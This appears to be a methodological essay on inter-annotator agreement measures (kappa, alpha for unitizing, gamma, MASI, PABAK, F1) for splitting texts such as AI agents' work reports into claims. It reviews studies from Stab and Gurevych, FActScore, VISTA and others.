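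The first sentence of the login report, "I fixed the login bug in auth.py and added 3 tests", has eleven words. One annotator marks the first seven words and the last three as separate passages, and the other marks the whole sentence as one. The long passage overlaps both short ones, and the disagreement scores are 0² + 4² = 16 and 8² + 0² = 64, for a total of 80. If the second annotator had marked nothing, the total would be 7² + 3² = 58. Under this formula, failing to split a sentence can therefore count as a worse disagreement than ignoring it, which is odd if the purpose is to find out whether both people noticed the same assertions.

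*Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) reports sentence-level kappa and alpha for unitizing on the same annotations. Three annotators independently marked the parts of the arguments in 80 student essays containing 1,441 sentences. In this study, the major claim is the writer's position on the essay's topic, a claim is a contestable statement that the writer argues for, and a premise is a reason for a claim.

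| Part of the argument | Agreement on sentences | Fleiss's kappa on sentences | Alpha for unitizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major claim | 97.9% | 0.877 | 0.810 |
| Claim | 88.9% | 0.635 | 0.524 |
| Premise | 91.6% | 0.833 | 0.824 |

The kappas measure agreement on whether a sentence contains a part of the given type, and the alphas also depend on where that part begins and ends. Stab and Gurevych consider the sentence scores a good approximation, because only 4.3% of the sentences contained parts of different types. But for claims the two scores differ by 0.11, which they attribute to one annotator often labeling a whole sentence as a claim when it also contained a premise. If a second annotator split the same sentence, the two would agree that it contains a claim but mark different passages.

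The gap shows that sentence-level kappa can be higher than the annotators' agreement on the units themselves. It doesn't measure exactly how much they disagreed about splitting, because the two coefficients estimate chance differently.

### Gamma

Alpha for unitizing doesn't allow one annotator's passages of the same type to overlap. The gamma measure of Mathet and colleagues (2015) does. It first looks for the best way to pair the annotators' passages, then calculates the disagreement that is left. If annotators only mark passages and don't assign types, the cost of pairing two of them is

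$$\left(\frac{|s_1-s_2|+|e_1-e_2|}{\ell_1+\ell_2}\right)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a passage, and a passage without a partner costs 1. The total, divided by the average number of passages per annotator, is the observed disorder. Gamma is 1 minus the observed disorder divided by the expected disorder, which comes from randomly rearranged versions of the annotators' own work.

In the eleven-word example, the best pairing matches the whole sentence with the seven-word passage and leaves the three-word passage unpaired. The match adds 0.05 to the disagreement and the unpaired passage adds 1, for a total of 1.05. If the second annotator had marked nothing, both short passages would be unpaired and the total would be 2. Under gamma, the coarse split is therefore a smaller disagreement than marking nothing, and this ranking fits claim splitting better.

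Gamma still compares only places in the text. Someone could link each claim to the words that prompted it and calculate gamma on those words. But B's three claims about the tests all come from "All 41 tests pass", so gamma would show only that B took three claims from that sentence and A took one, not what the claims were. Two annotators who drew completely different implications from the same words would appear to agree.

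### Alpha with sets of claims

Another option is to keep the sentence as the fixed item and treat the set of claims an annotator takes from it as the label. This needs a distance between sets, and Passonneau's MASI distance is the best known. (Passonneau has applied alpha to several tasks with set-valued labels, among them the summary content units covered in the next section.) For sets $P$ and $Q$ it is

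$$d(P,Q) = 1 - J \cdot M,$$

where $J$ is their Jaccard similarity. $M$ is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they have nothing in common. An annotator who only leaves claims out therefore gets a smaller penalty than one who also adds different ones.

Under the strict rule, A and B share one of four distinct claims in the first sentence of the login report, and each has claims that the other lacks, so the distance is 1 − 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.92. In the second sentence, B's set contains A's only claim, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.78. In the third sentence, the distance is 0. The average distance is 0.56 and the expected distance is 0.91, so alpha is 0.38.

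That number depends heavily on the choice of distance. Alpha would be 0.47 with plain Jaccard distance, and 0.29 if only identical sets counted as agreement. Artstein and Poesio warn that researchers can justify several distances between sets, that each gives a different alpha for the same data, and that the values become hard to interpret.

The correction for chance also changes alpha very little here. Expected distance comes from comparing sets of claims from different sentences, and A's claims about the config will never match B's claims about the tests. In a long report, nearly all of these comparisons have a distance of 1, so alpha is close to 1 minus the average observed distance. Similarly, kappa approaches F1 when the range of possible claims is huge, because there is hardly any chance agreement to remove.

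Alpha with MASI needs a matching rule before it can start, because someone has to decide when two differently worded claims are the same member of a set. The measures handle the difficult cases as follows:

| Measure | Reworded claims | Implied claims | Overlapping claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa on sentences | Doesn't compare claims | Doesn't compare claims | Doesn't compare claims |
| Kappa on words | Only if each claim is linked to words in the text | Can't tell them from stated claims | No |
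| Alpha for unitizing | Only if each claim is linked to words in the text | Can't tell them from stated claims | No |
| Gamma | Only if each claim is linked to words in the text | Can't tell them from stated claims | Yes, by position |
| Alpha with MASI | Yes, if the matching rule does | Yes, if the matching rule does | Only as separate claims or as the same claim |

In the last column, "overlapping" can mean that two claims use some of the same words or that they share some of their meaning. Gamma can handle the first case. Neither gamma nor MASI can give partial credit in the second, such as for A's "the change fixes the login bug" and B's "the login bug was fixed in auth.py". A researcher could design a set distance that does, but the result would then also depend on how that distance was designed.

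### Rare categories

Once the claims are fixed, kappa and alpha can be used, and the main difficulty is rare labels. If almost every claim is supported, two annotators will agree on most of them by chance. Expected agreement $A_e$ is then close to 1, so $1 - A_e$ is tiny and a handful of disagreements has a large effect on the coefficient.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme example of the difference between raw agreement and kappa. The study compared language models' labels for 200 runs of coding agents with the majority label of three people. The labels were based on logs, not agent reports. One question was whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its execution environment, such as installing packages that the task didn't require. On this question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human label on 98% of the runs, but kappa was −0.01.

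Do and colleagues correctly attribute most of this to the rarity of violations, but the two numbers also imply that the model and the people never flagged the same run (assuming that both figures cover the same 200 runs). An agreement of 98% on 200 runs means 4 disagreements. If the model and the people had flagged even one violation in common, kappa would have been at least 0.32. A kappa of −0.01 also requires that each side flagged at least one run. The same arithmetic applies to Gemini 3 Flash, which Do and colleagues chose as their main judge and which had 92.5% agreement and a kappa of −0.01 on this question. So the low kappas weren't just a statistical artifact. Neither model showed in this sample that it could find the violations people found, though with so few violations the sample is weak evidence either way.

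Kappa is also informative on their question of whether an agent had read the right files. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people on 85% of the runs, but its kappa was −0.01, which means that chance would also have given about 85%. Gemini 3 Flash had 96.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.85.

A rare label doesn't always have a low kappa. Stab and Gurevych's annotators also marked which parts of an argument support or attack each other. They worked from a single merged list of parts, so the set of 4,922 pairs was fixed. They marked only 0.9% of the pairs as attacks and 18.4% as support, yet kappa was slightly higher for attacks (0.737 versus 0.708). Each disagreement lowers kappa more when a label is rare, but kappa can still be high if annotators find the same rare cases.

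A common remedy is prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. With two categories, it replaces the estimated chance agreement with one half:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{A_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2A_o - 1.$$

The adjusted score is only percent agreement on a different scale. With two categories, it equals S, an older coefficient that assumes random annotators would use every category equally often. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses.

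In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) report both kappa and PABAK for two people who coded 100 messages from an AI agent that helped users reflect on their careers. For the code "challenge", which marks messages where the agent raises a doubt the user hadn't raised, kappa was 0.34 and PABAK was 0.86. They attribute the low kappa to the code's rarity, but also say that "challenge" was the hardest judgment in their codebook.

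A PABAK of 0.86 means that the coders agreed on 93 of the 100 messages. With seven disagreements on a rare code, kappa is 0.34 only if one coder found two challenges and the other found the same two plus seven more. One coder found more than four times as many challenges as the other, a difference that the PABAK of 0.86 does not reflect. F1 for the code is 4/11, or 0.36, just above kappa, which cannot exceed F1.

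A better addition to kappa is the agreement on each label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide to agreement measures for medical tests, recommends this for rare traits, because shared negatives otherwise dominate overall agreement. Agreement is $2a/(2a+b+c)$ on the positive label, which is again F1, and $2d/(2d+b+c)$ on the negative label. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the example above, these values are 0 and 0.99.

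### Which measure to use at each stage

For selection, kappa on sentences is reasonable as long as the paper also gives the four counts it is computed from. In agent reports, the rare label will often be "not a claim", so agreement on the rejected sentences matters most.

Selection and splitting should have separate scores. Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022), in *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, did something similar with 2,209 sentences from news articles, which annotators had labeled for three elements of a plot. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a sentence had any plot element. Average kappa for which elements it had was 0.71 over all sentences and 0.83 over those where the annotators agreed on whether there were any. That suggests much of the disagreement was about whether there was anything to label. However, the 0.83 includes sentences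 in which both annotators found nothing, and those count as agreement on all three elements. For claim sets, the equivalent would be F1 on only the sentences that both annotators selected, so that sentences both rejected can't inflate the score.

If annotators mark passages without rewording them, gamma is the best fit, and alpha for unitizing is an alternative when passages can't overlap. If they write claims in their own words, F1 with a stated matching rule is the appropriate measure. Alpha with MASI is worth considering for large groups of annotators, but it would need the same matching rule and a justification for using MASI as the distance.

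When annotators correct a machine-drafted list of claims, kappa can measure their agreement on which drafted claims to keep, because that list is fixed. There is no fixed list of claims they might add, so agreement on those has to be measured with F1.

For verdicts on fixed claims, kappa or alpha is the right choice, together with agreement calculated separately for the label "unsupported". If a sample has only a few unsupported claims, none of these measures will be reliable for that label, and the only real solution is to annotate more reports that are likely to contain false claims.

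## Studies in which people split texts independently

Two people split a text independently if neither sees the other's list or a machine's draft. Few studies have published how closely independent splits match, and the ones below used summaries, health videos, research papers and news comments, not agent reports. They also differ in what annotators were given before they started splitting, which makes their scores hard to compare.

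### Content units in summaries

Nenkova and Passonneau introduced an early version of the task in 2004 with the Pyramid method, a way to evaluate machine-written summaries by their content. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes the method as having two steps. Annotators first read several summaries that different people wrote of the same material and list every unit of information in them, called summary content units. Someone then checks which of these units a machine's summary contains.

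Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that express it. Usually very few units appear in all the summaries and most appear in only one, so the units sorted by weight form a pyramid.

The weights give annotators a reason to split. Suppose four people summarize what the agent did in the login example. All four mention that it fixed the bug, but only two name auth.py. The annotator has to make the file a separate unit, because one unit can't have a weight of both four and two. But this helps only where summaries overlap. The annotator has nothing to compare with a unit that appears in only one summary, or with any claim in a single agent report.

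Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) discuss how reliably people annotate content units, and Passonneau has measured this reliability using alpha with sets as labels. In *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, Teufel and van Halteren did similar work on "factoids", atomic units of information that summaries share. They used 20 summaries of one text and 50 of another, and describe the annotation as highly reproducible.

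That is encouraging, but annotators in this kind of work decide both how to split each summary and which pieces of different summaries have the same content. Someone who splits a single report makes only the first decision, and good agreement on the two together doesn't show how well people agree on splitting alone.

### From statements to claims

*Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* has separate scores for selecting statements and for splitting them into claims. Two annotators with backgrounds in language processing and discourse analysis read transcripts of 60 YouTube videos about the drug Ozempic, testosterone therapy, collagen supplements and fasting. They picked out the relevant statements, then split each one into atomic claims, replacing pronouns with names where necessary. Under their rules, "Ozempic helped me lose weight, but it made me constantly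 nauseous" contains at least two claims. The final collection has 652 statements and 1,191 claims.

| Topic | F1 for extracting statements | Agreement on splitting them |
|---|---|---|
| Ozempic | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Testosterone therapy | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Collagen | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Fasting | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether both annotators split the same statements, which makes the second column hard to interpret. Its breakdown of working time lists a single consensus phase, after independent extraction, splitting and labeling, which suggests that each annotator split the statements they had extracted. But the paper also reports kappas for the claim labels, which require a common list of claims, so the annotators must have aligned their claims at some point.

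In the Ozempic scores, agreement was 0.78 on statements and 0.89 on claims. The claims score probably covers only statements that both annotators had, whether or not they had agreed on them beforehand. If claims from statements that only one annotator had extracted counted as disagreements, agreement on claims could hardly be so much higher than agreement on statements, unless the unshared statements were unusually short or the rule for matching statements was very strict about where they start and end.

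In that case, 0.92 overestimates how closely two people's complete claim sets would match. Multiplying the two means gives about 0.86, and for Ozempic the product is 0.69. These products are rough because they assume that shared and unshared statements contain the same number of claims and that both scores work like F1.

Still, 0.92 indicates real agreement about splitting. An annotator who never split anything would have 652 claims against 1,191, so their pooled F1 couldn't exceed 0.71 even if all 652 matched. A lower score would be more worrying here than for longer texts, because the average statement contains only 1.8 claims, which leaves little to disagree about.

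Six of the 15 Ozempic videos were mainly personal narratives, compared with one or two for each of the other topics. People may find it harder to pick out claims from a story than from an explanation, though four topics are too few to show this. The same annotators agreed more on the subject of each claim for Ozempic (kappa 0.89) than for any other topic, so people can disagree about which claims to select and still agree on how to label them.

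### The same number of claims, but different claims

In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators much less freedom. The texts were single sentences from research papers on sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text. Each sentence named at least one task, dataset, method or similar entity, and annotators decided whether the sentence made a contestable assertion about that entity.

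For each claim, annotators filled in a template with a subject, an object and one of 13 predicates. Twelve were specific, such as "outperforms" and "requires", and the last was OTHER. The annotation tool highlighted entities, so annotators could usually click on a subject instead of writing one. It also showed the two sentences before and the two after the one being annotated.

Four computational linguists, two doctoral candidates and two postdocs, practised on seven papers and then annotated the same 60 sentences from other papers. The results for these sentences were:

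| Decision | Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a claim? | Alpha | 0.80 | 0.66–0.92 |
| How many claims does it contain? | Raw agreement | 93% | Not given |
| What is the subject? | Alpha | 0.64 | 0.46–0.78 |
| What is the object? | Alpha | 0.65 | 0.45–0.81 |
| What is the predicate? | Alpha | 0.46 | 0.23–0.66 |

The 93% isn't on the same scale as the alphas. Sentences with claims had 1.8 claims on average, so annotators were mostly choosing between small numbers and would often have agreed by chance. But the low alphas also reflect differences in content. In one sentence, the subject could be a model called PBAN or the longer "PBAN + fine-grained + bidirectional attention". Two annotators who chose different subjects would each record one claim, but about different things. Claims match only if all three parts do, so agreement on complete claims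 must be lower than agreement on any single part.

Many of the predicate disagreements came from the template itself. OTHER was involved in 56% of them. When a sentence said that one kind of information "complements well" another, one annotator chose OTHER and wrote in "complements", a second chose "is-suited-for" and a third chose "is-comparable-to". They may all have understood the sentence in the same way but found no predicate that matched it. If so, adding a fourteenth predicate would have raised alpha without changing how they read the sentence.

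The intervals are wide because only about 23 of the 60 sentences contained claims. The two intervals overlap considerably, so these data can't show whether subjects are easier to agree on than predicates.

### Agreement by language when people start from a draft

Song and colleagues also worked with single sentences, and had three annotators produce claim sets for each. All three started from the same machine draft, so the study's scores are a useful contrast but don't measure independent splitting. Native speakers annotated the sentences from French, Chinese and Azerbaijani biographies, but all the claims were in English.

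| Language of the sentence | F1 when partial matches count | F1 when only exact matches count |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 80.3 |
| French | 98.0 | 85.7 |
| Chinese | 98.6 | 81.9 |
| Azerbaijani | 91.1 | 73.9 |

The scores are out of 100 and use existence-based matching, with a language model as the judge. Under the strict rule, annotators agreed at least as well on the French and Chinese sentences as on the English ones, so having to translate didn't obviously reduce agreement. The Azerbaijani scores are lower in both columns. Perhaps the Azerbaijani drafts were worse and needed more correction, but the annotators and sentences also differed between languages, so we can't tell from the table which of these mattered.

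The sentences were also easier than average. Song and colleagues chose them partly because the machine's claims covered them well and needed little rewording. This made the annotators' work manageable, but it probably raised agreement beyond the effect of starting from a draft.

F1 is 12 to 19 points lower under the strict rule than under the loose one. So even with a common draft, a fair number of claims had more detail in one annotator's set than in another's.

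### Whole comments

Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, collected 120 reader comments under Czech and Slovak news articles. Two of nine annotators received the full text of each comment, with no draft claims. They had to find every claim the public would want checked and write it as an atomic claim that makes sense without the comment. Comments contained 3.1 claims on average. One score therefore reflects both how annotators selected claims and how they split them, as it would if they were extracting claims from an agent's report.

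To compare two claim sets, the language model Phi-4 rates the similarity of every pair of claims from 0 to 4. The Hungarian algorithm then picks the best one-to-one pairing, and unpaired claims get zero. Two annotators' claim sets for the same comment scored 47.7 out of 100 on average.

This score differs from an F1 of 0.48 because partial similarity earns partial credit, which raises it, while differences in the number of claims lower it more than they would lower F1. Suppose one annotator writes two claims, and the other writes the same two plus two more. F1 would be 0.67, but the score of Makaiová and colleagues appears to average over the larger set, which would give 50. In their data, two annotators' sets differed in size by 2.07 claims on average, a very large difference for texts with about three claims. Much of the shortfall from 100 could therefore come from differences in how many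 claims people wrote, even where they agreed on the ones they had in common.

One annotator accounts for part of the disagreement. Makaiová and colleagues recalculated agreement leaving out each annotator in turn and found one outlier, who had misunderstood parts of the task. Without him, agreement was 51.8. If the nine annotators each worked on the same number of comments, agreement on the comments he worked on averaged only about 33. Removing whoever agrees least with the others tends to raise the average, but his misunderstanding was an independent reason to exclude him.

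The score also depends on the similarity measure. For the same pairs of annotators, BERTScore, which compares embeddings, gave 53.8, and a measure based on the edits needed to turn one text into the other gave 28.3. The edit measure is unsuitable because some pairs wrote the same claim in two different languages.

### Why a model can match people better than they match each other

Makaiová and colleagues also had language models extract claims from the comments, and write that models "appear to align with humans more consistently than human annotators align with each other". With Phi-4 as the judge, however, only GPT-4o mini beat the human score, with 49 against 47.7. The other three set-ups scored between 44.7 and 46. More of them beat the human score under the other two measures.

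The comparison also favors the models. For each comment, a model's claims were scored against both annotators and only the higher score counted, whereas two annotators have just one score between them. For any two scores $x$ and $y$,

$$\max(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2},$$

so taking the higher one adds half the gap between them to the average. GPT-4o mini's lead was 1.3 points. If its scores against the two annotators typically differed by more than 2.6 points, the whole lead comes from this rule. That seems very likely, given how much the annotators' sets differed in length.

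GPT-4o mini's lead over people also disappears when the annotator who misunderstood the task is excluded. People then scored 51.8 against each other and GPT-4o mini scored 49.8, even though the model still had the advantage of being compared with the closer annotator.

Even in a fair comparison, the model can score higher than people without splitting texts better than they do. If one person writes two claims and another writes six, a model that writes four is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Being in the middle raises its score but doesn't make its claims more accurate or more useful for checking.

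There is some evidence that this happened. On a separate set of 60 comments, whose claims the first author had extracted alone, GPT-4o mini again scored best, with 45.3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7's 41.3. When the models were told how many claims to write, Sonnet rose to 66.9, while GPT-4o mini rose only to 51.0, the lowest of the four models. Its earlier lead had come largely from writing fewer claims. People who compared the models' claim sets without knowing these scores didn't favor GPT-4o mini. It received 38 votes to Sonnet's 40 when the models weren't told how many claims to write, and 20 to Sonnet's 53 when they were.

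The study implies that one person's claim set is a weak standard for judging a model on texts like these, since a second annotator might score only about 50 against it. Someone would have to look at the claims that don't match to tell whether the model is right about them.

### What the protocols changed

The studies differ in almost every respect that might affect agreement:

| Text | What annotators split | Form of the claims | Preparation | Result |
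|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health videos | Statements they had extracted | Free text | Pilot transcripts used to develop topic categories | Agreement of 0.92 |
| Research papers | Single sentences | Template | Practice on seven papers | Same number of claims in 93% of cases, alpha of 0.46 to 0.65 for their parts |
| Biographies | Single sentences | Corrected machine drafts | Written instructions | Strict F1 of 74 to 86 out of 100 |
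| News comments | Whole comments | Free text | No practice round reported | Similarity of 48 out of 100, or 52 without one annotator |

People may agree well on statements and badly on whole texts, but this table is poor evidence for it. The four results use four different measures. The comments were also the most informal texts, and their annotators apparently had the least preparation. Any of these differences could explain a low score.

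Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies because fewer conditions differ, and they support a few narrower conclusions. The health annotators' agreement on selection varied much more between topics than their agreement on splitting. Verma and colleagues' annotators usually agreed on how many claims a sentence contained without necessarily agreeing on what those claims were. In the Czech and Slovak data, one person's misunderstanding lowered agreement by four points.

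None of the studies had people split the same texts under two protocols, so the effects of the protocols are mostly guesswork. The best argument for a calibration round, in which annotators split a few texts and discuss the differences before the real work starts, is that it would probably have caught the misunderstanding in the Czech and Slovak study. Verma and colleagues ran a pilot but don't report agreement before and after it, so its effect is unknown.

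Templates remove differences in wording, which makes agreement easier to calculate, and they require annotators to state what each claim is about. But they also create disagreements when no category fits. Testing whether a template raises agreement overall would require the same people to split comparable texts with and without one.

Granularity rules can conflict. Makaiová and colleagues count "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist" as one atomic claim if the text presents it as an inseparable unit, while the stricter definition of Zhang and colleagues would make it two. Either rule could produce good agreement, but the first requires annotators to judge what the writer meant to keep together, and they may well disagree. In the login report, that rule could justify either A's two claims about auth.py or B's single claim.

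Zhang and colleagues tried to make splitting easier by having annotators work on one factual sentence at a time, with the question and the neighboring sentences in view. The context helped annotators replace pronouns and fill in omitted words. This sensible procedure produced about two claims per factual sentence, but they don't report how well annotators agreed, so there is no evidence that it made people more consistent. Their conclusion that GPT-3.5 has a "significant gap compared to humans" therefore rests only on the model's distance from the reference set.

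Finally, it matters whether one of the annotators wrote the guidelines. That person knows how the guidelines were meant to work, even in cases the text doesn't cover, so their agreement with a colleague may depend on conversations that a new annotator never had. Verma and colleagues excluded that person when calculating the alpha of 0.80 for detecting claims, so that figure is a better estimate of what others could achieve with the same guidelines. They don't report the alpha with that person included, so the size of the effect is unknown here too.

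### How far the results carry over to agent reports

The Czech and Slovak study is closest to splitting an agent report. Its annotators received a whole short text with about as many claims as a typical report, and had to decide what counted as a claim and how to divide it. However, the texts were news comments, which may be sarcastic, angry or hard to follow without the article, while an agent report is mostly a factual account of work. Deciding what counts as a claim should be easier for agent reports, so I expect agreement to be higher than 48 or 52 on the same scale, but no study has tested this.

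The scores for health statements and single sentences are less relevant to that combined task because they leave out some or all of the disagreement about what to select.

The finding from Verma and colleagues probably applies to agent reports too, since they are also full of names that annotators can include or leave out. Suppose two people fill in the action and object in a template for "I fixed the login bug in auth.py". One enters "fixed" and "the login bug", and the other enters "edited" and "auth.py". They agree that there is one claim, but a checker would test the login for the first entry and look for a file edit in the log for the second.

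The annotators in these studies had only the text and sometimes its immediate context. Someone who splits an agent report may also have the user's request and the log, and could use them to decide what "Done" covers or whether to list a test run as a separate claim. Two people's claim sets could then be more alike if both use the same log entries, or less alike if only one of them reads the log.

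## Studies in which people correct a machine's claim set

Writing claims from scratch is slow, so many researchers have a language model split the text first. Annotators then keep, edit or delete each claim and add any that the model missed.

This changes what agreement between two annotators means. When A and B split the login report from scratch, they reached a strict F1 of 0.55. Suppose a model had drafted B's six claims and both annotators corrected that draft. A might object only to "the suite has 41 tests" as too trivial to list. If A deletes it and B keeps everything, their F1 is 0.91, although neither has changed their mind about how to split a report.

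### The first figures, and what they measure

In *FActScore*, the best-known version of the procedure, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured how many of the facts in machine-written biographies were supported by Wikipedia. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each sentence into short facts, and annotators revised the lists. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience, then labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

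Two freelancers labeled the same 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in those of PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine to a language model. These figures measure how often the freelancers gave the same label to facts from a shared list. Min and colleagues don't report whether two people revising the same draft list would have produced the same final list.

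The percentages are also not corrected for chance. If the doubly labeled sample had the same mix of labels as the full data, kappa would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. These values still show good agreement, but the drop from the first system to the last is larger than in the raw percentages. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable cases, such as whether someone who produced one music video is "a producer", and 21% were plain mistakes.

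The only evidence about splitting is that experts split the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. It isn't clear whether a "case" is a fact or a sentence, but the experts evidently wanted larger claims more often than smaller ones.

Some of the model's ways of splitting claims seem to have survived the revision. The examples in its prompt split off facts like "Willie Nelson is an artist", and the annotated data includes "ASAP is a TV show" as a separate claim from "She has appeared in ASAP". Someone writing the list from scratch might well not have included the claim that ASAP is a TV show.

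Later researchers have relied on models for this step. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, cite Min and colleagues, among others, as evidence that strong models split text reliably. They had GPT-5 split chatbots' answers into 7,907 claims and asked crowd workers to check the splits. Three workers agreed on 98.9% of the splits for questions with definite answers and on 97.9% for open-ended ones.

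This is agreement that a split is acceptable, which is much easier to reach than agreement on how to split. A and B would probably each approve the other's claims about the login report, so their approval rate could be 100% even with an F1 of 0.55. GPT-5 is also a far better model than InstructGPT, so its drafts may have needed fewer changes. But this check can't show how many changes people would have made if they had been asked to edit the drafts.

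### Three students correct the same drafts

In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on corrected claim sets. Their system checks what a chatbot says throughout a conversation, and they tested it on 140 conversations from four existing collections. Annotators worked on 227 chatbot messages, each paired with a reference document.

DeepSeek-V3 drafted the claims. Its instructions were to replace pronouns with names and to list everything the speaker stated or implied, including opinions and presuppositions. The sentence "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" therefore produces two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the assistant knew.

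The annotators were three linguistics undergraduates. Their training consisted of a 15-minute video and a one-hour session in which they labeled seven examples together. They then worked independently. They marked each drafted claim as correct, edited it or deleted it, and on the same screen chose one of five labels: verifiable, contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope or abstention. They could also add claims. After the team resolved disagreements, there were 888 claims, or 3.9 per turn, about as many as in a typical agent report.

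Before that resolution, the three claim sets overlapped as follows:

| Annotators | Jaccard similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| First and third | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Second and third | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The two columns give the same information because each pair's F1 can be calculated from its Jaccard similarity. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the procedure gives "stable and reproducible" claim sets even though annotators were free to change them. But that freedom lowers agreement only if annotators use it, because any drafted claim that two annotators both leave unchanged matches automatically.

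### How much of the agreement could come from the draft

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose one annotator leaves a share $p$ of the drafted claims unchanged and another leaves a share $q$, that they choose which claims to change independently of each other, and that a changed claim no longer matches anything. Both sets are still as long as the draft, and a claim matches only if both people left it alone, so

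$$F_1 = pq.$$

Solving this for the three pairs gives change rates of about 2%, 7% and 13% for the three annotators. The table could therefore have come from three people who each changed a few claims at random, with no agreement about which claims needed changing. In that case, kappa for the labels "changed" and "left alone" would be 0.

Two annotators could also get the same F1 while agreeing perfectly about which claims were faulty. If both changed the same 14 claims in every 100 but their replacements never matched, F1 would be 0.86, but kappa for which claims to change would be 1.

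Neither extreme is likely. Three unknown rates can also fit most sets of three scores, so the fit is no evidence that the students edited at random. The published scores aren't enough to tell these cases apart. We would need to know which claims each student changed, and Lewis and colleagues report no edit rates. They also didn't have anyone write claims without a draft. If their released data includes each student's edits, someone could still calculate the kappa.

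The paper also doesn't state how it matched claims when calculating the overlap scores. For comparing labels, it counted two claims as the same if their text was identical or their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. If the overlap scores used the same rule, an edit that only added a detail may often have counted as no change, because Song and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.9 for pairs that differed in this way. If only identical text counted, correcting a typo would have lowered the score. The students' real differences could therefore be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

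They also had little time to reconsider the splits. Each person had under seven hours for all 227 turns, or less than two minutes per turn and about 28 seconds per claim. In that time they had to read the conversation and the document, review each claim and choose a label.

### Label agreement on the claims that matched

Krippendorff's alpha for the five labels was 0.832. Lewis and colleagues calculated it only on matched claims, since two people can't disagree about the label of a claim that only one of them has. This leaves out the places where people split the text differently, which may also be harder to label.

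In the login report, A and B would be compared only on the three claims that match. This would leave out their differing claims about auth.py, although whether the login bug is really fixed is probably the hardest question in the report. A and B could have an alpha of 1 on three easy claims and still tell the user different things about whether the agent had done its job.

We can roughly combine agreement from the two stages. The 888 final labels were 418 verifiable, 227 out of scope, 213 lacking evidence, 22 abstentions and 8 contradicted. With this mix, an alpha of 0.832 means annotators gave the same label to about 89% of the claims they shared. On average, a pair shared 75% of the distinct claims in their two sets. Multiplying 89% by 75% gives 67%, so for about a third of the distinct claims, one annotator either lacked the claim or labeled it differently. That is noticeably less agreement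 than a reader might infer from 0.83 or 0.86. The estimate assumes that the same matching rule applied at both stages and that the original labels had about the same mix as the final ones.

Lewis and colleagues also claim in their abstract that splitting text into claims improves agreement between annotators. The study can't show this, because everyone worked with claims and nobody judged whole turns for comparison. The new labels differed from the collections' original ones for 26% of turns, usually because the students found something unverifiable that earlier annotators had accepted. Lewis and colleagues suggest that splitting may have made people look more closely, but acknowledge that different instructions could also explain the difference.

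### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to give answers close to a value one has already seen. Nobody seems to have tested it on claim splitting, but Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran a careful experiment on grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. They took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, and annotators marked each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of dependency.

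For each sentence, one person wrote the annotation from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of an automatic parser, Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another, RBG. The correctors didn't know whether a draft came from a person or a program. Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against each of the three corrected versions. The scores below are the percentage of words for which the parser got both the dependency and its type right.

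| Where the corrected version started | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers were equally good when people wrote the reference themselves. Each scored six or seven points higher when the reference was a corrected version of its own output, and about two or three points higher when it was a corrected version of the other's. So people left in place many parser choices that they wouldn't have made themselves. A model that splits reports would probably get a similar advantage if someone scored it against corrected versions of its own output.

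These choices were often worse as well as different. Where the versions differed, a fifth person ranked them without knowing their source, and preferred the one that started from a person's work 57–64% of the time. That share was 74–85% where someone had approved a choice that only one parser had made, and 52–58% where both parsers had made the same choice. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from the peculiarities of individual parsers.

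Anchoring could be stronger or weaker in claim splitting than in this experiment. The annotators here had trained for two months and then annotated together for five months, which Berzak and colleagues think made them harder to influence, while the linguistics students had just over an hour of preparation. More importantly, a word usually has one correct part of speech, whereas a sentence can be split in several acceptable ways, so an annotator has less reason to overrule the draft. But claims are in plain English, and a false or missing one may be easier to notice than a mistake in a grammatical tree.

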